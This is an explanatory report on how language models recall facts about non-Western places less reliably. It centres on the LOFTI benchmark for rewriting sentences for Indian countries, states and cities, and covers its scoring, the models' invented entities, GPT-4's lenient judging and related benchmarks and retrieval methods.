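# Western-Centric Factual Bias in Language Models and Its Measurement by Localized Rewriting

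## What Western-centric factual bias is and how it can be tested

Western-centric factual bias is the tendency of a language model to recall, state or choose facts about Western countries more reliably than facts about other countries. One way to test for it is to give a model a true sentence about one country and ask for an equally true counterpart about another. For example, the original sentence might state that Rishi Sunak became British prime minister in 2022 and has led the Conservative Party since then. The natural counterpart for India would state that Narendra Modi has been prime minister since 2014 and is the leading figure of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

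The example comes from *LOFTI* (Simon, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) for rewriting sentences about the rest of the world for places in India. The sentence about Sunak is the reference sentence. Sunak is its entity, the named person, company, place, work or event that a sentence is about, and India is the target location. In localized rewriting, which LOFTI calls localized text transfer, the model has to replace the entity and its facts with a true counterpart from the target location while keeping the form and purpose of the sentence. The benchmark's hyperlocality level records how narrow the target location is: 1 for India, 2 for an Indian state and 3 for an Indian city.

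Even the Modi rewrite has a trap in it. A British prime minister normally leads the governing party, but the BJP's presidency is a separate post, which Amit Shah took over in 2014. Simon and colleagues variously describe Modi in their paper as the party's leader, a senior leader, a member and, in one sample sentence, its president since 2014. That last version has the right person and a false detail. (The reference sentence has aged too, since Sunak left office in July 2024.)

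Other rewrites fail earlier, at the choice of entity. When the target was the state of Maharashtra, the open model Mixtral replaced the Japanese manga artist Masashi Kishimoto with an invented Marathi cartoonist and an invented comic series with sales of three million. For the Indian town of Khandra, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced a Swedish Olympic athlete with Milkha Singh, a real and very famous runner, but called him a native of Khandra when he was from Chandigarh. Both models are now generations old, but the kinds of error are still worth distinguishing.

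LOFTI's three scores do that to some extent. Entity correctness (EC) is the share of rewrites whose entity belongs to the target location and is a fair counterpart of the original. Common-question correctness (CQ) is the share of common questions that the rewrite answers correctly. These questions fit both the original entity and its counterpart, such as a request to name a current prime minister. Factual correctness (FC) is the share of all rewrites that have a correct entity and no false detail. A rewrite with the wrong entity scores zero on all three, even if other details are correct, as Singh's Olympic dates are.

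### How a model comes to hold a fact

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text by having it predict the next word and adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to improve its predictions. Nobody labels the statements in that text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. Facts enter the parameters because they help with prediction. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can then state without looking anything up.

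How reliably a language model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting, for each question in a quiz set, the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with ten thousand. To check whether the documents caused the difference, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus, and trained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.

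Kandpal and colleagues found that people did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. But those people had the background text in front of them and the models did not, so the retraining experiment is stronger evidence.

The mechanism is fairly well understood. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, describes how training on a frequent fact repeatedly shifts the parameters in the same direction, while a rare fact produces only a few weak shifts that later training can overwrite. For a rare name, the model can often lower its prediction error more easily by learning what usually comes next in sentences of that kind than by learning the fact itself. The fictional cartoonist looks like a product of this, because the sentence consists entirely of typical details,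 none of which are true.

When a newer model fails to recall a rare fact, it may still have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about the fact. The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it stored, it recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed fifth and 63.3% from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering closed part of that gap.

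So a model that fails a question about an Indian town may have stored the answer but be unable to produce it from the question as worded. It is uncertain how far this applies to local facts, because Wikipedia mostly covers well-documented facts and Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views rather than by country. Facts about a local athlete without a Wikipedia page could still be missing from the model altogether.

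When a language model can't recall a fact, it often answers anyway and may hallucinate, which means generating a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often this should happen with arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only that training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Later training could teach models to decline instead, but most benchmarks give zero for both a declined answer and a wrong one, so guessing raises a model's expected score. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. One answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it ranks lower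 on accuracy alone.

Localized rewriting gives a model little room to decline. LOFTI's prompt requests a target sentence and leaves a blank to fill, so a model that lacks the knowledge will tend to invent something. Open questions allow other outcomes. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) lists three to expect for poorly documented countries: confidently stated made-up figures, generic description, and refusal. Counting false statements would catch only the made-up figures.

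The obvious remedy is retrieval, which means finding outside documents and giving them to the model as evidence, so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on the training text, though search systems still did somewhat worse on facts with little documentation. Search can also introduce its own bias. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models with web search draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do. Simon and colleagues caution that a model that doesn't understand well what a local entity is may misread accurate evidence about it.

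### Three faults under one name

People use "Western bias" for at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

When a fact is missing, the model cannot answer correctly about a place even if the question names it, as with Khandra's athletes. It matters to a developer whether the model never stored the fact or only fails to retrieve it, but the user gets the same wrong answer.

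A model shows a Western default when it can state the local fact but gives a Western one because nothing in the question ruled it out. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) studies this with locale-ambiguous questions, such as "What is the emergency number?", which name no country even though the right answer depends on it. In the paper's example, a model has Indonesia's drinking age in its parameters but gives the American one when asked in Indonesian. Defaults affect the choice of names as well as rules. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) describes a strong preference for entities associated with Western culture, even when models work in non-Western languages.

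Unfair judgement concerns opinions about places and their people. A model could have every fact about Nigeria right and still rank Nigerian applicants unfairly. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models with 100 neutral forced-choice prompts and found that some kept picking a particular region even when the options were equivalent according to the prompt. Studies of models that disadvantage applicants of certain nationalities also fall into this category.

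From here on, factual bias means missing facts and Western defaults, not unfair judgement. The two can be hard to tell apart in a single answer. If a model suggests Disneyland to someone in Hyderabad who wants an entertainment resort, it may never have stored Ramoji Film City, or Disneyland may have been the more likely word. Repeating the question with the place named shows which explanation is right. GPT-4's answer for Khandra was Milkha Singh, the most famous Indian athlete available, so a fallback need not be Western.

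### Two families of test

Most researchers test regional knowledge by asking the same kind of direct question about many countries and comparing the average scores. The answers are easy to mark because they are usually short and there is usually only one correct answer. However, these questions don't test whether a model can find local equivalents. A model can give a country's population correctly but fail to identify which of its companies would be a sensible stand-in for Ford.

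Rewriting tasks test that second kind of knowledge. The model has to work out what role the original entity plays, find something that plays the same role elsewhere, and get the details right. This is closer to what people want when they ask for a lesson or an advertisement adapted to their own country. The results are also much harder to grade, since a state may have dozens of suitable singers, and a low score can come from either a poor sense of what counts as a counterpart or poor knowledge of the place.

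Both families usually name the place. Mor-Lan and colleagues object that this removes the ambiguity and so hides which country the model would assume by default. The objection is sound, and it means that LOFTI and most country-by-country quizzes mainly test for missing facts. Testing for defaults requires questions that don't specify the country.

### What a fair comparison needs

A gap between two regional averages is evidence of bias only if the questions were equally hard, and using one template for every country does not guarantee that. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) gave models the date and time in one city and asked for the time in another, across 289 cities in 217 countries. They expected a Western advantage and found none. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight open models in their main test, did well on African countries and worse on North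 America.

Daylight saving may be part of the reason, since most of the United States and Canada change their clocks and most of Africa does not. It accounted for about a quarter of the errors that Holtermann and colleagues examined by hand in their hardest task. Familiarity with the city names had a clearer effect. Accuracy was about 54% for pairs of names that the model scored as fairly predictable text and about 30% for pairs it scored as very unlikely.

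A benchmark's mix of questions can also mislead. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, draws 78% of its items from North American content, so its overall score is a poor measure of performance elsewhere. Its results are worst for Africa and Asia, but those for South America match or exceed those for the rich regions, on a small sample. Unless the South American items were matched to the others for difficulty and fame, that result could reflect either the models or the choice of source pages.

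Human experts are expensive to use as graders, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. This works tolerably when the judge has an answer key. Mor-Lan and colleagues, for example, checked 80 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92%. Without a complete key, the judge needs the same knowledge that is being tested. Simon and colleagues found that GPT-4 as judge mostly scored rewrites 0.1 to 0.2 higher than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also missed a decline in its own rewrites for Indian cities that the humans saw, the kind of error that hides regional gaps. Human marking can err in the other direction. LOFTI's annotators had to fail any sentence containing a detail for which they could find no evidence online, which is harsher on places with little web coverage.

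A test for Western-centric bias needs a Western comparison group, the requirement researchers most often skip. Every target location in LOFTI is in India, and scores fall as the target narrows from country to city. Scores might fall similarly from the United States to Ohio to Dayton. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of the decline is due to the places being in India and how much to their being small.

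### North, South and West

Studies differ in how they sort countries into comparison groups. Global North and Global South are loose labels for richer and poorer groups of countries. Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The World According to LLMs*, publish full lists of the countries in each group. *Global-Liar* (2024), a fact-checking study, and *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), which tests models on travel routes, group countries by broad region instead.

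| Study | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Lalai and colleagues | 23 countries: the United States, Canada, 17 in Europe, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea | the other 149 countries studied |
| *Global-Liar* | North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific | Africa, Latin America, Middle East |
| *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* | North America, Europe, Southeast Asia | Africa, Middle East, Oceania, South America, South Asia |

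Australia is in the North and Indonesia in the South on the first list, but their positions are reversed on the last. The "North–South gap" is therefore a different quantity in studies that use different lists, so averaging the gaps would not be meaningful.

"Western" is no more exact. Lalai and colleagues define a Global West of 32 countries by cultural tradition. It includes Poland and Greece, which are outside their Global North, and excludes Japan and South Korea, which are in it. The models' behaviour does not match the label closely either. The default that Mor-Lan and colleagues measured is specifically American, and among English-speaking countries, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa were under-represented. When Lalai and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about famous people, the models identified Australians least often, slightly less often than Africans. Some apparent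 Western bias may be a bias toward the United States and a handful of large, heavily documented countries.

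## LOFTI: rewriting sentences about the world for places in India

*Text Fact Transfer* (Balepur, Huang and Chang, 2023) proposed a predecessor of LOFTI, a task of the same name in which a model reuses an existing text for a new subject. The model gets the source text, its topic, the new topic and a collection of true sentences about the new topic, and has to replace the facts while keeping the wording. For example, a sentence about Joseph Stalin belonging to the Communist Party should become one about Nelson Mandela belonging to the ANC.

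Their system, ModQGA, picks out each replaceable fact in the source and generates a question that the fact answers, such as which party Stalin belonged to. It then replaces Stalin's name with Mandela's in the question, looks up the answer in the supplied sentences and puts it where the original fact was. It favours answers at the same level of detail as the original, so "rural", describing a campus, becomes "suburban" and not "California".

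ModQGA, with about 0.8 billion parameters, did better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on most measures. On short biographical statements, an automatic checker rated 62% of ModQGA's sentences as supported by the true answer, compared with 20% of GPT-3.5's. Giving GPT-3.5 relevant sentences from the collection raised its figure only to 22%.

LOFTI gives the model a location instead of a new topic, and the basic version provides no supporting sentences. The model therefore has to choose the new topic itself before it can fill in any facts about it.

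### Building the benchmark

Simon and colleagues, who work at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and in Amazon's Alexa division, released a first version of LOFTI in July 2024. The final version appeared in 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a publication of the field's main conference. LOFTI contains 1,100 pairs of entities, each with one from outside India and one from India. The pairs cover 99 categories, including airlines, caves, haunted places and YouTubers, with about ten pairs in each.

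Of the originals, 651 come from the United States or Europe and 449 from elsewhere. Simon and colleagues chose this mix so that most would come from countries that common training corpora cover well. A failure is then more likely to come from the Indian side of the pair.

The target is India as a whole for 369 pairs, an Indian state for 391 and an Indian city for 340. The annotator guidelines illustrate these hyperlocality levels with universities. The University of Melbourne becomes the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay for India, the University of Central Florida becomes the Central University of Kerala for the state of Kerala, and the University of Miami becomes Bharathidasan University for the city of Tiruchirappalli.

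Human annotators paired each original entity with an Indian counterpart. An original could appear in several pairs, but a counterpart in only one. The two had to be similar in more than category, so Taylor Swift could be paired with the pop singer Neha Kakkar but not with the sitar player Ravi Shankar. The reference sentence, which describes the original entity, came from Google or Wikipedia, or from an annotator if neither had a description. The open model Mixtral then drafted the Indian sentence. This was easier than the test task because the prompt named the Indian entity.

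The annotators had to correct Mixtral's drafts heavily. As the Indian counterpart to a sentence about Ford, Mixtral wrote a passage on Tata Motors that left out the headquarters and added a list of vehicle types and a revenue figure. The annotators added the headquarters and cut the extras so that the text matched the sentence about Ford. Mixtral also drafted the common questions, and the annotators deleted any that fitted only one of the two entities.

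Two annotators worked on each portion of the data independently, and a third picked the better version. Thirteen people took part. The annotation and the grading of the models' output together cost about 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,200). The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed.

Some errors survived. One item asks for a counterpart to *A Tale of Two Cities* for Cheruvathur, a town in Kerala. The answer key gives David Davidar's novel *The House of Blue Mangoes*, which takes place in Chevathar, a fictional village with a similar name. The key therefore appears to fail the benchmark's requirement that the entity belong to the target location. However, graders can accept any suitable entity, not only the one in the key, and 835 of the 1,100 pairs have more than three such entities.

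### How the scores work

The three scores combine marks of 1 or 0 that a grader gives each rewrite: E for the entity, F for the details and C for each common question. If E is 0, F and all the C marks are 0 too. For N rewrites, where rewrite i has mᵢ common questions:

EC = (1/N) Σᵢ Eᵢ

CQ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

FC = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ

CQ pools all the questions, so a rewrite with three questions counts more than a rewrite with one. CQ can therefore be slightly higher than EC, as it is in one of the results below.

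In one of the benchmark's items, the reference sentence describes the Statue of Liberty as a colossal neoclassical sculpture on Liberty Island in New York Harbor. The target location is Gujarat, and the annotators' counterpart is the Statue of Unity, on the island of Sadhu Bet near Vadodara. Mixtral's draft called it a "contemporary" sculpture, but the annotators removed that word. They also rejected two of Mixtral's three questions, including one about where to find a sculpture of liberty. The final questions ask for a famous colossal sculpture and for a famous statue.

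Suppose that three models then produce the following rewrites. The rewrites are invented for illustration.

| Rewrite for Gujarat | E | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue of Unity, on Sadhu Bet near Vadodara | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Statue of Unity, on an island in the Sabarmati river | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Thiruvalluvar Statue, on an island off Kanyakumari | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The middle rewrite has the right entity but a false detail, because the Statue of Unity stands in the Narmada, not the Sabarmati. The last rewrite is entirely true and closely parallels the original, since both describe a colossal statue on an island, but it scores zero because Kanyakumari is in Tamil Nadu. Across the three rewrites, EC is 2/3, CQ is 4/6 and FC is 1/3.

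A low FC can therefore come from choosing the wrong entity, or from choosing the right one but getting its details wrong. Dividing FC by EC separates these causes, because it gives the share of rewrites with a correct entity that also have no false details. Here it is 1/2. Simon and colleagues don't report this ratio, but their published scores are enough to calculate it. It corresponds roughly to what the text fact transfer task measures, where the new topic is already known.

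### Results for countries, states and cities

Human graders scored two models on all 1,100 items. Neither model could look anything up. "GPT-4" refers to GPT-4 Turbo. The FC ÷ EC columns are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

| Target | Items | GPT-4 EC | GPT-4 CQ | GPT-4 FC | GPT-4 FC ÷ EC | Mixtral EC | Mixtral CQ | Mixtral FC | Mixtral FC ÷ EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
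| India | 369 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| A state | 391 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| A city | 340 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| All | 1,100 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Both models do worse as the target narrows. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the gap between the scores for India and for its cities is too large to be chance. The drop from country to state is less certain, since GPT-4's EC was 0.83 at both levels in a random subset of 250 items that the graders also used.

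GPT-4's FC is lower for cities than for India mostly because it finds the right entity less often. When it does find one, it gets all the details right 79% of the time for India and 75% for cities. If that rate had stayed at 79%, FC would still have fallen from 0.67 for India to about 0.59 for cities, compared with the actual 0.56. For Mixtral, wrong entities account for about 0.10 of the 0.16 fall, and more false details about correct entities account for the rest.

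The final version of the paper adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, on the subset of 250. Its EC fell from 0.79 for India to 0.65 for states and 0.50 for cities, while FC fell from 0.61 to 0.44 and 0.43. (Its CQ for India was 0.80, just above its EC.) At city level, half of its rewrites had the wrong entity, but 86% of the others had no errors. That percentage is rough because the subset has few city items, but it is consistent with GPT-4's results. Simon and colleagues also tested two versions of Mixtral with web search, which improved its scores but did not remove the decline.

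### Results by subject

The kind of entity matters about as much as the level. These are the scores for five of the paper's ten groups of categories:

| Group | Items | GPT-4 EC | GPT-4 FC | Mixtral EC | Mixtral FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and landmarks | 73 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Buildings, monuments and companies | 174 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Entertainment | 274 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
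| Professions | 220 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Incidents | 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The published table puts FC before CQ for Mixtral and after it for GPT-4. These differing orders are correct, because weighting each column by its number of items gives averages close to the overall scores only if the columns are in the order shown.

The "Professions" category consists of people, such as singers, scientists and politicians. "Incidents" covers wars, accidents and natural disasters. It has 40 items, which gives a margin of error of around 0.15, so its exact rank is unreliable. The gap between people and buildings or companies is much more reliable. Mixtral got every detail right for 74% of the buildings and companies it chose correctly, but for only 45% of the people.

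Simon and colleagues attribute the low scores for people, entertainment and incidents to the many possible counterparts and the lack of evidence about them. The lack of evidence is a plausible cause, but the number of counterparts is a surprising one, since having more acceptable answers should make it easier to find one. Perhaps categories with many possible answers also have mostly obscure members. People also move, which makes it harder to say where they belong. For example, GPT-4 chose Anant Pai, the creator of the *Amar Chitra Katha* comics, as Masashi Kishimoto's counterpart in Maharashtra. Pai came from Karnataka but made his career in Mumbai, and the graders accepted him.

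### What the failures look like

The paper describes two main types of error. Mixtral often invented entities when the target was a state or city. Both models also chose real entities from a related category or from a wider area than the target.

Mixtral sometimes gave its invented people the names of real ones. It called its cartoonist for Maharashtra Rahul Aware, the name of a well-known wrestler from that state. For Eric Lemming, the Swedish athlete, it offered "Surendra Kumar Singh", who it said had competed in the shot put and javelin at three Olympics. Simon and colleagues identify Singh as a politician from Madhya Pradesh. In both cases the model attached a career copied from the reference sentence to an Indian name that probably appeared in its training data in another context.

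GPT-4's answer for Lemming, the runner Milkha Singh, is more revealing than it first appears. Khandra, the target, is the name of a village in Haryana that is home to Neeraj Chopra, the javelin thrower who became India's first Olympic champion in athletics in 2021. Lemming was an Olympic javelin champion too, so the annotators almost certainly had Chopra in mind. (West Bengal also has a Khandra, which does not help the model.)

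Chopra is one of the most famous people in India, and GPT-4 must have seen a great deal of text about him, but text that leads from his village to him is rare. Most text that mentions both starts from Chopra and gives the village as a detail, whereas the task requires the model to start from the village. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often store facts they can't produce when asked.

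Other errors come from copying the structure of the reference sentence too closely. One reference sentence describes Johns Hopkins as the first American university modeled on European research institutions. A model correctly replaced it with the Indian Institute of Science but claimed that this institute had also followed the European model, so a grader failed the rewrite. The answer key credits the institute with a different "first" instead. A model has to recognize when a detail has no counterpart, but the instruction to preserve the sentence discourages leaving that detail out.

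### Asking for an answer instead of a rewrite

LOFTI also has a question-answering variant, in which the model gets one of the common questions, a target location, and the reference sentence as an example answer. Simon and colleagues tried just adding the location to the question, but this often worked less well.

They report human-graded results only for Mixtral, on 250 items with 447 questions:

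| Mixtral, 250 items | India | States | Cities | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC, rewriting | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| EC, question answering | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| FC, rewriting | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| FC, question answering | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

For states and cities, the model's answers had a correct entity exactly as often as its rewrites did. Among outputs with a correct entity, 92% of the answers had no false detail, compared with 58% of the rewrites. This is probably because an answer can be short and leave out details the model is likely to get wrong, whereas a rewrite has to match every detail in the original.

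The wrong answers again tend to be famous people from a wider area than the target place. One question required an actor from Thanjavur, a city in Tamil Nadu, with a career of more than two decades. Mixtral gave Kamal Haasan, a major star of Tamil cinema who comes from a different part of the state. The answer scored zero, although the details about his career were correct.

So much of Mixtral's low FC comes from the demands of rewriting, but its trouble with cities does not. That appears in both formats.

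### Why GPT-4 was too generous as a judge

Simon and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the rewrites. It first identified the entity in each rewrite and checked it against the answer key. If the entity matched, GPT-4 could compare the rewrite with the true sentence in the key. If not, the key served only as an example of a good answer, and GPT-4 had to rely on its training to judge whether the entity was real and suitable.

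This fails when the entity is fictional but plausible. One reference sentence was about the Free Spirits, an early American jazz-rock band, with Delhi as the target. The key gives the band Indian Ocean. Mixtral answered with the Mystic Moods, supposedly a Delhi group that recorded an album called "A New Dawn" in 1972. GPT-4 gave full marks on all three scores, reasoning that this was also an Indian band in a similar category. The human grader noted that it does not exist. (There was a Mystic Moods Orchestra, but it was American and played easy listening.)

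GPT-4's explanation for the facts score mostly repeats the claims in the rewrite as though they were evidence for themselves. With nothing in memory to contradict a statement, it treated the statement as true. This happens more often with obscure places, so the judge is most generous where the models are weakest:

| EC for Llama 3.3 70B | India | States | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
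| GPT-4 as judge | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The judge's scores agree with the human scores for India but don't reflect the human scores' decline for states and cities. With Mixtral's rewrites on the full benchmark, the judge overestimates EC by 0.04 for India, 0.08 for states and 0.13 for cities.

Simon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's scores are unreliable in absolute terms but can still show trends across models. This is reasonable for overall rankings, since its EC scores rank GPT-4, Llama and Mixtral in the same order as the human scores do. It does not hold for trends across levels of locality, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

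Checking the rewrites claim by claim did not solve the problem. FActScore splits a text into single claims and reports the share that are true. On 250 of Mixtral's rewrites, the score was 0.70 when GPT-4 checked the claims and 0.56 when humans did. Simon and colleagues blame GPT-4's tendency to accept false claims and also the splitting itself, because a claim taken out of its sentence may lack the context needed to check it.

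### Does the decline show Western bias?

Simon and colleagues describe LOFTI as a reliable measure of a model's geographical bias. The tested models often fail to find or describe Indian counterparts, especially for cities, but LOFTI has no Western targets for comparison. Three features of the test could produce lower scores for cities even if a model had no preference for any country.

One possible reason EC declines from countries to cities is the number of acceptable answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being able to name any given suitable entity, and that these chances are independent. It will name at least one suitable entity 99% of the time if there are ten (1 − 0.6¹⁰), 78% if there are three, and 40% if there is only one, even though it knows each entity equally well. A country has more singers and companies than a city does, so EC should fall as the target narrows, in India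 or anywhere else. LOFTI labels each pair by whether it has more than three possible counterparts, so comparing countries and cities within each label would show how much of the decline this explains.

Another is the rule that graders must fail any detail without evidence online. The rule can't have a very large effect on GPT-4's details, since the share of its correct-entity rewrites with no false detail falls by only four points between India and its cities. But missing online evidence could also affect EC, because a grader can't tell a real local musician with no web presence from an invented one.

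The city level also mixes Mumbai and Kolkata, which have huge populations and large English-language presses, with lesser-known places like Cheruvathur. A single average for cities therefore combines the effect of narrowing the target location with the effect of choosing obscure places.

The most direct check would be to run the test in reverse. Both sentences in each LOFTI pair are true, so a researcher could give a model the sentence about the Statue of Unity and ask for a counterpart in New York. If models did much better in that direction, at the same level of locality, it would be far stronger evidence of a Western advantage. It still wouldn't show whether the cause was geography or fame, because the Statue of Liberty is better known than almost any monument. To separate the two, researchers would need pairs matched for how much people have written about each subject.

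### Local facts inside the United States

American tests give some idea of how well models know local facts in a rich, heavily documented country. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The questions come from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums, and cover facts such as when a monitoring programme began at a particular glacier in Montana or what a county's median household income is.

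The best model without web access, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5% of the non-numerical questions correctly. GPT-4.1 got 47.0%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 39.7% and GPT-4o got 32.8%. On numerical questions, where an answer had to be within 2% of the true value, Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best without web access, at 12.8%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o both got 6.2%, though GPT-4o attempted only 40% of these questions and GPT-4.1 attempted all of them.

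The grading behind these figures is more reliable than GPT-4's grading on LOFTI because the judge was given the correct answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 96% of a sample of 200.

Web search lowered GPT-4.1's score on non-numerical questions from 47.0% to 35.6% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5% to 56.8%. The paper reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but its results table shows a gain of 4.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it.

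Gao and colleagues argue that the low scores reflect a basic mismatch between the design of current models and local knowledge. Part of their evidence is that larger models in the Qwen family did no better than smaller ones. The scores may also have a simpler explanation, since Kandpal and colleagues showed that models recall facts poorly when few documents contain them. An AI model wrote many of the questions, each from a single news article or forum thread, and one of the paper's examples of a good question asks which consulting firm a city hired to evaluate its zoning. There may be almost no other text containing the answer. A lifelong resident might not know it either, and the paper gives no human score for comparison.

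The 52.5% on LocalBench and the EC of 0.75 on Indian cities are not comparable, because LocalBench accepts one specific answer while LOFTI accepts any suitable entity. LocalBench shows that models can do badly on local facts even within the region they supposedly favour. It can't show whether they do worse in India, and the paper notes that its findings may not apply to other countries.

Scores also do not always fall as places get smaller. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compares urban and rural areas of the United States using more than 12,000 questions from the same kinds of sources. Models did better on urban areas when the questions came from local news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the social media result to slang and more complicated conversations in urban areas. They describe the problem as too little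 data for rural places and too little precision for cities.

LOFTI's reference sentences are encyclopedic descriptions, which are closer to news than to forum posts. The American results therefore suggest that models would do worse on small Indian places than on large ones, for reasons not specific to India. They also suggest that the size of the gap depends on the kind of text the questions are drawn from. A version of LOFTI built from what people in Khandra or Kolkata discuss online might rank the two places differently.

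### Newer models and other tests of India

The newest model that Simon and colleagues tested in LOFTI came out in 2024, and Mixtral dates from 2023. Developers have since replaced all the tested models several times, so the scores are not a guide to what current systems can do. On the subset of 250, GPT-3.5 had an FC of 0.48 and GPT-4 had 0.63, which already suggests rapid change.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a later test with 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, covering subjects such as food, law, literature and sport. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, the experts also listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each point a weight. An LLM judge checks each answer against this list and scores it by the share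 of available points it earns. The judge has much more guidance than GPT-4 had when grading LOFTI, but the scores still depend on the experts having foreseen the ways an answer could be right.

OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on these questions over the last couple of years but still have substantial room to improve.

Some of that remaining room for improvement comes from how OpenAI chose the questions. It tried each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of them failed. OpenAI warns that this could put its own models at a disadvantage, so comparisons between GPT-5 and other companies' models are hard to interpret. OpenAI intends the test for tracking progress within one family of models, but the filter can exaggerate gains there too, because a model used to select the questions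 starts from an artificially low score.

Most of IndQA's questions are in Indian languages and many require reasoning, so a model's score could rise because its Hindi or its reasoning improved, even if it knows no more about India. LOFTI avoids the language problem by being entirely in English, but it can't detect facts that a model would give only in Marathi or Tamil. IndQA also has no matching questions about France or the United States, so it can show that models are improving on India but not whether the gap between their performance on India and on the West is narrowing.

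## Rewriting and fact-checking with retrieved evidence

The LOFTI scores given so far come mostly from models without retrieval. Simon and colleagues also tested Mixtral with web search, in two systems that compare a draft with search results and then correct it. Search made the details far more accurate but improved the choice of entity less.

### How RARR corrects a draft

Both systems adapt a method that Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *RARR*. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision, and attribution here means pointing to a source that supports a statement. RARR takes a finished draft from any language model and works through four steps:

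1. **Questions.** A language model reads the draft and writes questions that cover its claims. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. **Search.** The system runs each question through Google, takes the top five pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. **Disagreement check.** The model works out what answer the draft implies and what answer the passage implies, and compares them.
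4. **Edit.** If the answers conflict, the model changes the draft to match the passage, altering as little as possible. Otherwise it leaves the draft alone.

One example in the prompts is a draft claiming that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. A search for how often this happens finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, and the edit changes only the interval in the draft.

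Gao, Dai and colleagues tested RARR on answers to factual questions written by Google's PaLM model. The share of sentences that the evidence fully supported rose from 35% to 43%, and human graders judged that 90% of the edited answers kept their original intent. An older editing system, EFEC, reached 48% but kept the intent of only 16% of answers, often because it dropped sentences or reduced a whole passage to a single sentence.

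A sentence can be false even when a retrieved article supports it, because the wording of a search can favor articles that match the draft. For example, one draft stated that California grows the most peaches. Searching for that sentence returned an article that supported it, but searching for which state grows the most peaches returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

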